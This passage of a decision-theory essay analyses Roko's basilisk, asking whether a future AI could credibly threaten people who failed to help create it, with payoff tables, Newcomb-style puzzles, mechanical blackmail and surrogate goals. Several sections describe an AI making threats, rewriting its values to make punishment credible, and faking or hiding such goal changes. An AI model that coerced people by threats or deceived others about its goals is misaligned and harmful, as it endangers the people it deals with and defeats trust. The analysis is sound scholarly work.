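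Published work on AIs that commit themselves usually has the AI do so before the human chooses. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) imagines an AI that wants a human to be nice to it and threatens to punish her if she is mean. The threat fails because she realises that punishing her would not be worth the AI's while. The paper's remedy is for the AI to rewrite its utility function, the measure of what it values, so that it would want to carry out the threat. This can work because the AI exists before she chooses and can let her know about the change. Roko's AI could rewrite itself in the same way, but only after the choice it wanted to influence. By the values it had when it considered the change, it would be committing resources to punishment and gaining nothing.

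*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) finds a similar limit from the victim's side. An agent can rewrite itself to refuse all future blackmailers, but that may not protect it in dealings that began before the rewrite, when someone with its original program could already have acted on a prediction of what it would do. The paper calls this danger "retro-blackmail". In the basilisk scenario the AI is the blackmailer, so the limit applies to its threats. An AI that reasoned causally and committed itself to punishing people on its first day would have reason to include those who might still respond, but not those whose chance to help had already gone.

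### Makers who build the punishment in

The people building the AI do exist when the human decides, and they could design it to punish everyone who knew about the project and did not help. This changes the last step of the game. Either the AI no longer chooses whether to punish, or its makers have given it values that make punishing worthwhile. If the human knows about the design, she is better off helping, and causal decision theory is enough to show this.

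Schelling gives everyday examples of people who give up control in this way. A police officer who has written a car's number on a ticket he cannot erase is safe from the driver's threats, because he can no longer let the driver off. Some trucks carry a sign warning thieves that the driver cannot control the alarm or the locks. Similarly, the AI would be a device for carrying out its makers' threat.

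The makers would then face the same problem as the AI. Suppose the AI is finished but not yet switched on. By then everyone has helped or failed to help, so the makers gain nothing more from the punishment. By backward induction, they will remove it if they still can, at least if leaving it in has any disadvantage for them. To make the threat credible, they would have to give up that power early, and convince people that they had done so, while they were still changing everything else about the machine.

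They would also need to know how to install such a rule. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss the opposite task, keeping a desire to harm others out of AI systems. They find it very unclear how, if alignment efforts had failed, an AI's goals would relate to the parts of its design that people can control. Makers who wanted to instill such a desire would have the same difficulty.

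Deliberately building the AI to punish non-contributors needs the fewest strange assumptions of the ordinary ways to make the punishment real. But it fits Roko's scenario badly, because he supposed that the punishment would follow from the AI's benevolence without anyone planning it. A project that openly built a machine to torture non-contributors would be an ordinary human threat, and people could respond by going to the police as well as by donating. Until someone announces such a project, people have no particular design to fear.

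### An AI that wants retribution

An AI might punish people because it wants to. Suppose it values punishing someone who did not help at *v*. If it has already prepared, it will punish her when *v* is greater than 4, and the policy as a whole pays for itself against a known refuser when *v* is greater than 5. With *v* at 6, the AI gets 1 by punishing her and 0 by leaving her alone. The threat would then be credible, even though the AI still could not change the past. (If *v* were above 55, the AI would actually prefer her to refuse, and would have no wish to frighten her into helping.)

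Macé and colleagues distinguish vengefulness, in which an agent values harming those it thinks have wronged it, from punishment as a means to another end. They suggest several ways training could make an AI vengeful. An AI with a reputation for spite might get its way more often, so training could favour spite as a form of commitment. In contests where only the best score counts, hurting rivals directly improves an AI's position. An AI could also learn vengefulness from people, who often retaliate when it does them no good, or develop it by accident through the way its training generalises.

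One of their examples closely resembles the equilibrium that Selten excluded. In it, several AIs train together until they all cooperate because each would punish any defection forever. Since none of them defects, the punishment never happens during training, and nothing corrects it for being too harsh. An AI could come out of training with a disposition to punish that no sensible calculation would justify. Such an AI might not reconsider when the time comes to punish, although backward induction assumes that it will.

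Experiments with language models offer limited evidence, and none of it concerns punishment for something people did before the model existed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that some of Google's models never forgave a defection in a ten-round game. The same models cooperated through round nine and then defected in round ten, when their partner could no longer respond. So their choices depended on whether any rounds remained, and none remain when the basilisk punishes.

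*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) studied a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish each other. Models tended to punish the players who had contributed most, although one larger model leaned towards punishing low contributors. The misdirected punishment appeared in the first round, before any player had punished another, so it was not revenge.

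Behaviour like that would defeat the purpose of a threat. The human has a reason to help only if helping makes her less likely to be punished. If punishment lowers her payoff by 100 and helping lowers it by 10, helping has to reduce her risk of punishment by more than 10 percentage points. If the AI is as likely to punish its helpers as everyone else, she loses the 10 and gets nothing in return.

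A vengeful superintelligence is therefore possible, and Macé and colleagues want to reduce the risk, though they are not confident that anyone can. But the basilisk needs a grudge specifically against people who knew about the AI and failed to contribute. People usually take revenge for an injury, and it is hard to see why training would teach an AI to treat someone's failure to donate before the AI existed as an injury to itself. If the AI is benevolent, a desire to torture such people would be a defect in its benevolence.

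### A reputation to keep

Punishing the human might also influence other people, who would be new players in the game and would choose after the AI has acted. Suppose the AI wants help from people alive after its creation, and each person's help is again worth 50. Finding and punishing one past refuser lowers the AI's payoff by 5 in total. If this raises the chance that a single onlooker will help by more than 10 percentage points, the AI gains overall. With 20 onlookers, an increase of half a percentage point each would be enough to break even. This incentive requires no backward causation, and a human who foresaw it would have a reason to help.

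The chain store paradox shows that punishment may not be worthwhile even when there are later players to deter. If everyone knows the AI's payoffs and which person will choose last, they know it gains nothing by punishing that person. The last person therefore has no reason to fear punishment, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier person in turn. But Rasmussen points out that the argument fails when there is no last round, and a superintelligence might expect to deal with people indefinitely. The argument also weakens if people think there is even a small chance that the AI enjoys revenge, because an AI that doesn't may then find it worthwhile to act as though it did.

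This makes punishment possible without making it likely. Rasmussen explains that an endlessly repeated game can have so many equilibria that showing a particular pattern of behaviour is one of them means little. An AI that punished everyone who had not helped might be in equilibrium with the people around it, but so might an AI that punished none of them.

This AI might also not care about its reputation. It was supposed to want help coming into existence, which it no longer needs. A superintelligence powerful enough to inflict the punishments Roko imagined would presumably have easier ways to get whatever else it wanted. Schelling adds that a reputation depends on other people knowing what was threatened and what happened afterwards. The AI would therefore have to punish people openly.

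The AI also never made the threat. A union that backs down from a strike it has announced loses credibility in its next negotiation, but an AI that ignores a threat Roko described on a forum in 2010 has not broken its word. If it wanted people to obey it in future, it could announce its own demands and punish the first person who defied them. Everyone else would learn much more about the consequences of disobedience from that than from seeing someone punished for a donation she never made.

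## When an AI might punish anyway because decisions are correlated

The case against punishing the human assumes that she is equally likely to have helped whether or not the AI binds itself to the threat policy. Ann's reason for not cooperating with an exact copy of herself rests on the same kind of assumption, which many people find hard to accept in her case. Roko's argument works only if the assumption is also false for the AI.

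### Players who think alike

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes putting a Prisoner's Dilemma to twenty friends for a magazine column in June 1983. Each friend chose once, without consulting anyone, and that choice was used against each of the other nineteen players. Two cooperators earned $3 each, and two defectors earned $1 each. When a defector was paired with a cooperator, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each player would make $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

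Hofstadter thought they should all cooperate. He argued that if the question can be settled by reasoning alone, everyone will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who separately divide 507 by 13 both get 39. Players who rely on reasoning alone will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and each prefers $57 to $19. He calls players **superrational** if they are rational and also take into account that the others are superrational.

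Fourteen of the friends defected and made $43 each, while the six who cooperated made $15 each. Even some of the six had not followed his reasoning. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector in an international journal.

This suggests that being clever and in the same position does not make people choose alike, though it does not refute Hofstadter's argument, which is about ideal reasoners. Two of the friends picked at random would have made the same choice about 56 percent of the time. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that both players choose alike is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

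The corresponding figure for Ann and Ben was 62.5 percent, which assumes that Ben is equally likely to match Ann's choice whether she cooperates or defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* generalizes the calculation by using a separate probability for each of Ann's choices. Let *x* be the probability that Ben cooperates if Ann does, and *y* the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Ann can then expect 10*x* dollars by cooperating and 15*y* + 1(1 − *y*) = 1 + 14*y* dollars by defecting.

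The figure of 62.5 percent assumes that a match is equally likely whichever she chooses, so that *x* and *y* add up to 1. Cooperating is never better if *x* and *y* are equal, so the result depends on the gap between them. Two players can be almost certain to match even when there is no gap. Suppose that Ann and Ben both have a long record of defecting against everybody. They will very probably match again, but if Ann cooperated this time, she would have no reason to think that Ben would too. The philosopher J. Howard Sobel used cases like this to show that a near-certain match is not enough to make cooperating better, and that Ann's choice must also be evidence about Ben's.

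Under **evidential decision theory**, Ann should use these conditional probabilities to choose the act with the best expected result, given that she performs it. Causal decision theorists accept the probabilities but deny that they give her a reason to cooperate, since her choice has no effect on Ben's. A causal theorist playing against her own copy would admit that cooperators in her position usually do better, but she would say that cooperating is only evidence that her copy is cooperative and does not make it so.

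### Newcomb's problem

The same disagreement arises in a puzzle in which only one person chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box A contains $1,000 and an opaque box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time has put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the player would take only B. She has already left, so the contents can no longer change.

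The evidential calculation gives an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking only B and $11,000 for taking both boxes. But taking A as well adds $1,000 whatever B contains. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 percent favoured taking both boxes and 31 percent favoured taking only B.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. He imagines two prisoners who can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves it. They get $1,000,000 each if both leave the $1,000 and $1,000 each if both take it. If only one takes it, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs are therefore ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

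Each prisoner now faces two boxes. One contains a thousand dollars, which the prisoner can see, and the other contains a million or nothing. Which it contains depends on something the prisoner cannot influence, a prediction in Newcomb's problem and the other prisoner's choice in the dilemma. Lewis says this difference is inessential, because one way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of them in a replica of their situation and watch. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of beads on an abacus, or another person in the same predicament, who would usually be a rather poor replica.

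Even a poor replica can be reliable enough that leaving the thousand has the higher conditional expectation. This holds when *a*, the reliability of the prediction averaged over the two choices, is above (1 + *k*)/2, where *k* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With these sums the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists José Luis Bermúdez among the philosophers who think the puzzles differ. He argues that players who are confident that they are good replicas of each other cannot take seriously the outcomes in which only one of them defects. That leaves them with two outcomes to consider, so they are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which needs four. This fairly describes Ann and her exact copy. But Lewis's argument does not need such confidence. In Ann and Ben's game, the evidential case for cooperating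 begins when their choices are 62.5 percent likely to match, and mismatches would still be common at that level.

Bermúdez also objects that Newcomb's predictor is not really a player, because she does not care how things turn out. This objection matters more for the basilisk. If Roko's AI is in the position of the person choosing between boxes, the human is in the position of the predictor, since she forms an expectation about the AI and either fills its "box" with help or leaves it empty. But the human cares a great deal about how things turn out. Newcomb's predictor always fills the box if she expects the right choice, whereas the human can predict that the AI will punish her and still refuse to help.

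Lewis would have taken both boxes and defected, however alike the two prisoners were. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, he explains that people like him think they have no choice between taking the million and leaving it, whether or not it is already waiting for them. Leslie (1991) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar cases. He imagines a double in another half of the universe who is sure to do whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone in the right way here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for making sure that things get done.

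### Alice, Bob and the past

Roko needed something like Leslie's view to hold between a person and an AI that does not yet exist. LessWrong's example of Alice, who knows the program of the later AI Bob and decides whether to leave him money, shows how he hoped to get it. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Alice works through Bob's program to find out what he will do if she leaves him nothing.
2. When Bob runs, he goes through the same steps and reaches the same result. In effect, Alice has had a copy of part of Bob in her head.
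3. Alice pays if the result is that he will punish her, and keeps her money if it is not.
4. Whether Alice paid therefore depends on how Bob's program treats people who do not pay. If Bob reasons by a logical decision theory, he can count her payment among the advantages of being an AI that punishes.

No message travels back from Bob to Alice, and it doesn't matter that she finishes before he starts. Lewis notes that a prediction in Newcomb's problem can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect the prediction.

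People often reply, correctly, that Bob cannot change the past, and logical decision theorists agree. Hofstadter considers a player who is about to choose after the other players' answers have been placed on the table in sealed envelopes. He compares her to someone who is dividing 507 by 13 and has a pile of envelopes containing other people's answers. She writes down 49, checks her working and corrects it to 39. The correction changes her belief about what the envelopes have contained all along, not the figures inside them. Similarly, a superrational player who reasons her way to cooperation learns what the others have probably written.

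The disputed claim is that the past does not depend on what Bob's program does. For causal decision theorists, this follows from the first claim. When they ask what would happen if Bob acted differently, they hold fixed everything his action does not affect, including Alice's payment. Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed only what does not depend on the output of the decision procedure itself. They compare the procedure to a sum that two calculators work out separately. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, and if the sum had come to something else, both would have shown something else. They call this relation **subjunctive dependence**, and their functional decision theory tells an agent to choose the output that would have the best results if every computation of the procedure produced it.

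Mere correlation between two things does not mean that changing one would change the other. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, painting the first one green would make no difference to the second. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers in this case often get cancer, so evidential decision theory, at least in its simplest form, recommends not smoking. Functional decision theory recommends smoking, because the lesion does not work out what people will decide. Functional decision theory therefore gives the same answer as evidential decision theory about the copy and the same answer as causal decision theory about the lesion.

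If Bob's program punishes people, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. The claim that Alice would have kept her money if the program had done otherwise is therefore about what would follow from something impossible, and nobody has a satisfactory general theory of such claims. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the main drawback of their account compared with causal decision theory. They respond that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for it to be false. The answer is easy enough for two identical calculators, but it is much less clear what a woman in the 2020s would have thought if a program that nobody had written yet had come out differently.

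### What the threat would be worth

Suppose, for now, that the human's choice depends on the AI's policy in this way, and that nobody would help without the threat. An AI that never punishes then gets 0. Let *q* be the probability that the human helps if the AI has the threat policy. The policy is worth 49*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 54*q* − 5 to the AI, so the AI gains when *q* is above 5/54, or about 0.093, which would be the case even if nine in ten people ignored the threat.

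The threshold is this low because the AI gains far more from the help than it loses by punishing. It rises if some people would have helped without the threat. If half of them would, an AI without the policy gets 25 on average, and the threat has to raise the proportion who help above 30/54, or about 56 percent. Roko's targets already gave to the cause, so it is probably wrong to assume that none of them would have helped without the threat.

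The calculation also assumes that the AI's policy influences the human but her policy does not influence the AI. In a dilemma between copies, each player's choice is evidence about the other's. Suppose the same is true here. As before, let *m* be the probability of a match, meaning that she helps an AI with the threat policy or refuses to help one without it. For the AI, keeping the policy is worth 54*m* − 5 and dropping it is worth 50(1 − *m*), so it should keep the policy if *m* is above 55/104, or about 0.53. The human should refuse if *m* is above 0.9.

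If *m* is 0.95, the AI expects 46.3 from keeping the policy and 2.5 from dropping it. The human expects to lose 5 by refusing and 10 by helping. If both act on these figures, she refuses and it punishes her, an outcome both thought unlikely. They cannot both have been right about the chance of a match. Ann and her copy avoid this problem because the same calculation leads both to cooperate. In the threat game, a strong correlation favours whichever side can treat its own policy as the one the other responds to, but the correlation doesn't determine which side that is.

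### Punishing someone who has already refused

Even when the policy's expected value is favourable, the AI faces another difficulty. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem choose without knowing what the other party has done, but Roko's AI must find out who helped before it can punish the right people. By then it knows that this particular human did not help, and that punishing her will lower its payoff by another 4.

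Yudkowsky and Soares discuss two puzzles of this kind. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city if he agrees to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She cannot make him pay, but she can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy, and dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Once he is safely in the city, both causal and evidential decision theory tell him not to pay. If he knows in the desert that he won't pay, he cannot honestly promise to, and the driver leaves him there.

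The other puzzle is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor has put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the player, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Causal and evidential decision theorists who see the million take both boxes. Functional decision theorists leave the $1,000, even though taking it would make them richer. They point out that a good predictor will nearly always show a full box to people like them and an empty one to everyone else.

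Updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed after Yudkowsky's timeless theory, builds in this behaviour. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after each thing it might observe. It picks the policy with the best expected result, judged by what it believed before observing anything, and follows that policy even when its observations show that doing so will gain it nothing this time. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their theory in which agents choose among policies.

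Roko's word "precommitted" makes the most sense if it describes an updateless agent. Such an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, so it doesn't need to have made the commitment earlier.

The AI would still have to go further than the hitchhiker. He pays the driver after she has saved his life, so the $1,000 comes out of a much larger gain. The AI loses 1 by following its policy when the threat has worked and 5 when it has failed. The hitchhiker would be in the AI's position if he had threatened the driver, she had driven off anyway, and he had then spent his last strength carrying out the threat.

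An updateless AI might punish anyway. If *q* is 0.2, the policy is worth 5.8 on average, although the AI ends up with −5 four times out of five. This looks less strange when many people are involved. Suppose a thousand people think about the AI and two hundred of them help because of the threat. The AI gains 9,800 from the helpers and loses 4,000 by punishing the others, so it is 5,800 better off than if it had been an AI that never punishes and nobody had helped. But the help has already arrived by the time the AI acts, so a causal reasoner in its place would keep the help and avoid the loss by not punishing anyone.

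It is also unclear what knowledge such an AI would have to disregard. The policy is supposed to be the best one as judged before any observation, but an AI that learned about people from historical records may never have been ignorant of how they behaved. If it judged the policy by what people actually did, the threat might well not have been worth making. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, as far as he knew, the basilisk had never "bitten" anyone. If fewer than one person in eleven helped because of the threat, an AI that used the true figure would have lost by keeping the policy.

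Yudkowsky and Soares give several arguments for acting this way. Causal and evidential theorists would bind themselves to leave the thousand behind if they knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes, and it seems odd to call an act irrational if it would have been rational to bind oneself to it. An evidential theorist would even pay for a blindfold, because seeing the million would lead her to take both boxes, and the predictor would foresee this. Most importantly, agents who follow the policy end up richer. Some causal theorists reply that it can be rational to want to bind oneself beforehand and also rational, if one didn't, to take the thousand afterwards.

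Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would agree with the updateless theorists. Tests of language models offer slight evidence at most. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and several colleagues asked a range of models questions about Newcomb-like problems. The models differed widely in which theory they favoured, and those that answered more of the uncontroversial questions correctly tended to lean towards evidential decision theory. Developers have since replaced those models with far more capable ones, and a model's answers about a puzzle may be a poor guide to what it would do with something at stake. In any case, an AI that followed evidential decision theory would not be a basilisk. It would cooperate with its copy and take only the opaque box, but it would not pay the driver once in the city, and it would have no reason to punish a human after seeing that she had refused to help.

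### What the human would have to know

Alice can respond to Bob's policy because the example gives her his program. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games with this kind of access, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If Ben submits the same program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different one, because the other player's program would then defect. Tennenholtz called this a **program equilibrium**. It does not require an unusual decision theory, because each player's choice of program affects what the other program does.

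Cooperation that depends on the programs being identical is fragile, because one extra space in Ben's program would make Ann's defect. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, described programs that search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with them, and cooperate if they find one. Two such programs will cooperate even if their code is quite different. A theorem in mathematical logic guarantees that both can find the proof, even though each program's cooperation depends on the other's.

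Nobody has written the program for Roko's AI, so a person thinking about it cannot compare the program with anything or search it for a proof. She has only a general idea of how superintelligences might reason, and people who have thought hard about the matter disagree about that. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that, as he understood it, no one on Earth knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to. The AI may know more about her than she knows about it, since it could perhaps reconstruct from old records how she thought. But that does not help unless she was able to respond to its actual policy.

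If she was not, the AI does better by leaving her alone and letting her believe in the threat. A bluffer usually has to worry that the other side will see through the bluff, but the human cannot inspect the AI, so she cannot tell whether it would punish her.

The source of her belief also matters. Suppose she fears the AI because she read a frightening post about it. Whoever wrote the post did not have the AI's program either, and would have written the same words if the AI had turned out to be harmless. Her fear might match the AI's policy, but only by coincidence, just as the two calculators happened to be pink. Then *q* does not depend on the policy, even under the logical decision theories, and the AI again loses at least 1 by having it.

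A defender of the basilisk can reply that this demands too much knowledge. The only part of a superintelligence's mind that matters here is the reasoning by which it decides whether to punish people who did not help, and that reasoning may be quite short: punishing refusers would have made people help, help is valuable, so punish refusers. If a human follows these steps and the AI does too, she has run the relevant part of its program without having seen the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to leave room for this, since they say that an imperfect model of an agent weakens the dependence without removing it. The thresholds are also low, since the AI needs a match of only 53 percent.

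However, the short argument must actually control the AI's behaviour. An AI could follow the same steps, notice that the action they recommend has drawbacks, and keep thinking. If it then rejects the action, the human has correctly reproduced one of its thoughts but mistaken it for a decision. To rule this out, she would need to know a lot about the rest of its mind after all.

The low threshold is also misleading because a rough guess about the AI will usually not change what the human does. Suppose she initially thinks the AI is as likely as not to have the threat policy, and her attempt to model it is right 60 percent of the time, whichever kind of AI it is. If she concludes that it is harmless, there is still a 40 percent chance that it will punish her for refusing. Her expected loss from refusing is then 40, so she helps anyway. If she initially thinks that only one such AI in a thousand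 would have the policy, concluding that this one does raises the probability to only about 0.15 percent, so she refuses anyway.

In both cases she does the same thing whatever she concludes, so the AI gains nothing by really having the policy. Her conclusion matters only if it moves her probability of punishment across 10 percent. For that, she has to be right more than 90 percent of the time if she starts from even odds, and more than 99 percent of the time if she starts from one in a thousand. A guess slightly better than chance can change what she does only if her starting probability was already close to 10 percent.

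This kind of accuracy is hard to get even with the short argument, because one of its premises is about the human herself. Punishing refusers would have made people help only if people who work through the argument decide to help. If they decide to refuse, the AI's reasoning fails at its first step, and it has no reason to punish anyone. Since it is consistent either for the AI to punish and people to give in, or for neither to happen, the human cannot fully predict what the AI will do until she has decided how she would respond to that prediction.

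## Who gains when one side can commit to a threat or to refusal

A separate payoff table can show the human's decision about how to respond to threats. In this table, she chooses a rule instead of choosing whether to help. She can help only if the AI has the threat policy, or she can adopt a **refusal policy** and never help in response to a threat. The AI either adopts the threat policy or leaves people alone. For now, we assume that both can commit to their choices.

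| | AI threatens | AI does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Human complies if threatened** | −10, 49 | 0, 0 |
| **Human always refuses** | −100, −5 | 0, 0 |

This table has two Nash equilibria. In one, the AI threatens and the human complies. She would lose 90 by switching to refusal, and the AI would lose 49 by dropping the threat. In the other, she refuses and the AI does not threaten. The AI would lose 5 by adding a threat, and she would gain nothing by becoming compliant. If each side holds out for the equilibrium it prefers, the result is the bottom left cell, where she gets −100 and the AI gets −5, the worst result for both.

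The first payoff table had only one equilibrium, because an AI that took the human's help as fixed did better by never punishing. Here, the human's help depends on whether the AI threatens her.

Refusing looks like a poor choice if the AI's policy is fixed. The refuser does worse by 90 against an AI that threatens, and no better than anyone else against one that doesn't. Refusing helps her only by influencing whether the AI threatens her. The AI's threat is similar, since carrying out the punishment only lowers the AI's payoff. Each side plans to accept a loss in a certain situation in order to prevent that situation.

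Refusal also has to be reliable. The AI gains by threatening anyone whose chance of complying is above 5/54, so the human has to refuse about 91 percent of the time. If she refuses nine times in ten, the AI can still expect to gain 0.4 by threatening her.

In the threat game, one player's binding commitment is enough to decide the outcome in that player's favour. A commitment by one player does much less in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no commitment by one side alone leads to mutual cooperation in that game.

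### Who counts as first

If the human commits to refusal and the AI knows this before it chooses, it leaves her alone, because it gets 0 that way and −5 by threatening her. If the AI commits first and she knows it, she complies, because she gets −10 that way and −100 by refusing. Committing first rather than second therefore gains her 10 and the AI 49. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise argues that the ability to commit strengthens whoever can use it carefully. One of its examples is ransomware, which works better for a hacker who can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

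The human acts first in time, so the AI can count as the first mover only if the human takes its later choice as given and responds to it. A shopkeeper may keep honest books in March because she knows that the inspector comes every June. If the human could work out the AI's policy in the same way, she would be adapting to a commitment that nobody had made yet.

She can make the same claim about her refusal. An AI choosing a policy has to consider how people would respond to it. If it concludes that she would refuse, it gains nothing by threatening her, so there will be no threat for her to predict. Its policy is then a response to hers. Someone who thinks the AI's policy comes first can answer that her refusal is a response to what she predicts about the AI. We can describe either choice as a response to the other, and the payoffs don't show which description is right.

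The human does have one advantage, because she acts before the AI exists. If she doesn't help, the AI can learn this from records as an ordinary fact about the past, so she can count as moving first without any unusual decision theory. The AI can count as moving first only if she has modelled it accurately, which nobody today seems able to do. But an updateless AI would reduce her advantage, because its policy would depend less on what she actually did than on what it would have expected from someone like her.

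### The case for refusing

Yudkowsky's rule, from his reply to Roko, was to accept trades that benefit both sides and ignore blackmail. A person who follows it has to ask why she faces a given choice. If a storm will do 100 worth of damage to her house unless she spends 10 on shutters, she should buy the shutters. But if someone will do the same damage unless she pays him 10, he may be making the demand only because he expects her to pay.

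Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe such a case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A researcher gets the source code of an AI that has become rich by trading stocks, and can use the code to predict the AI perfectly. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the AI can stop it. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if the AI is almost certain to pay.

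Once the virus is out, an AI that follows causal decision theory will pay, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and so releases the virus. An AI that would refuse never faces the demand. A causal reasoner that can bind itself to refuse before the researcher gets the code will want to do so, and may even pay for the chance.

In the **retro-blackmail** problem, that chance comes too late because the researcher already has a copy of the AI's original program. The AI can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, and the researcher knows this. If the AI were going to make itself refuse, the researcher could work that out from the original program and would leave the AI alone.

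A causal reasoner still rejects the change, because it believes its own decision cannot affect the researcher's model of it. If the AI refuses in the model, there will be no blackmail whether or not the AI rewrites itself. If it pays in the model, the researcher will blackmail it either way, and an AI that has made itself unable to pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an AI sure of the second case would give up as much as $49 million to prevent the change.

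In their view, an AI can escape the simpler problem by reasoning like an updateless agent. To escape retro-blackmail, it must also recognise that the researcher's model will reach the same decision it does.

The human's position resembles retro-blackmail if the AI bases its policy on a general model of how people respond to threats. A causal reasoner would treat that model as fixed, since her decision can't change how people generally behave. If she also believed that the model had led the AI to adopt the threat policy, she would help. She would see her refusal as a reason for the AI not to threaten her only if she thought the model depended on the same reasoning she is going through.

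Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a simpler case, **mechanical blackmail**, in which a program carries out the threat. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it. She runs it only if she predicts the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

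A blackmail victim who follows causal or evidential decision theory pays when the letter arrives. Someone who follows functional decision theory would refuse, so the blackmailer doesn't send them a letter.

Refusing can still be the better policy if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.09 percent chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. People who refuse then lose $900 on average, while people who pay always get the letter and lose $1,000. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing even to someone who has received the letter, knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly, and is about to lose a million dollars. If the error rate is above 0.1 percent, refusing loses more than $1,000 on average, and the theory recommends paying. (The paper gives 0.011 percent as an example of such a rate. This looks like a slip for 0.11, since at 0.011 percent refusing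 would lose only $110 on average.)

The break-even point is the demand divided by the harm, which is 10/100 in the running example. If the AI would always threaten people who would comply, refusing is the better policy as long as the AI punishes fewer than one refuser in ten.

The basilisk is a weaker threat than mechanical blackmail because the human never gets a letter and the AI still has to decide to carry out the punishment, unless its makers built it in.

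### Changing what one wants

An agent could also commit to refusing by changing its preferences. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström suggest that an AI could publicly change its utility function so that giving in to blackmail would be terrible for it. Blackmailers would then expect it to refuse even a threat it believed, and would probably leave it alone. This works under causal decision theory too, because refusing is now the better choice even after the threat has arrived. The paper also describes an AI that rewrites itself to make its own threats credible.

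Suppose the human could do the same, and let *g* be the additional loss she would suffer from complying. Complying would give her −10 − *g*, and refusing would give her −100, so she would refuse if *g* were greater than 90. If the AI knew this, it would not threaten her, and she would never suffer the additional loss.

The AI can make its threat credible with a much smaller change, a desire for retribution worth a little more than 5. If neither side gives way, the human loses 90 more than she would by complying, while the AI loses only 5 more than it would by leaving her alone, so the AI can hold out much more easily than she can.

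The change protects an agent only if others can see it. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI would do even better if it could convince others that it had changed its goals without doing so. It might also change them but hide a virus near its code that would later restore the old ones. Other agents would therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake, which the human cannot get about an AI that doesn't exist yet.

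The same paper makes a stranger proposal, in which an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible changes itself to hate green ones. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal. This is close to what researchers call a surrogate goal, a goal given to an AI so that threats target that goal instead of what the AI's owner values.

Researchers have begun to try this with language models. A prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) instructs a model to ignore empty or weak threats. Its examples include a delusional person who threatens an immortal being with death, and a restaurant customer who demands $10,000 from the owner and threatens to destroy a meal. But the prompt also instructs the model to "ALWAYS give in to highly effective threats". A model that obeyed it would belong in the top row of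 the commitment table, since it would comply with exactly the threats that a capable opponent would make. A surrogate goal could still limit the damage if such an opponent carried out its threat, but it would not help the human, because she cannot choose what would hurt her.

### When the AI punishes refusers anyway

The obvious objection to refusing is that the AI might carry out its threat, and the human would then lose 100 instead of 10. The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill have criticised functional decision theory for recommending choices of this kind. Once the blackmailer's letter has arrived, the victim can no longer avoid it and must lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. It seems perverse to choose the larger loss on the grounds that people who would choose it rarely get such letters.

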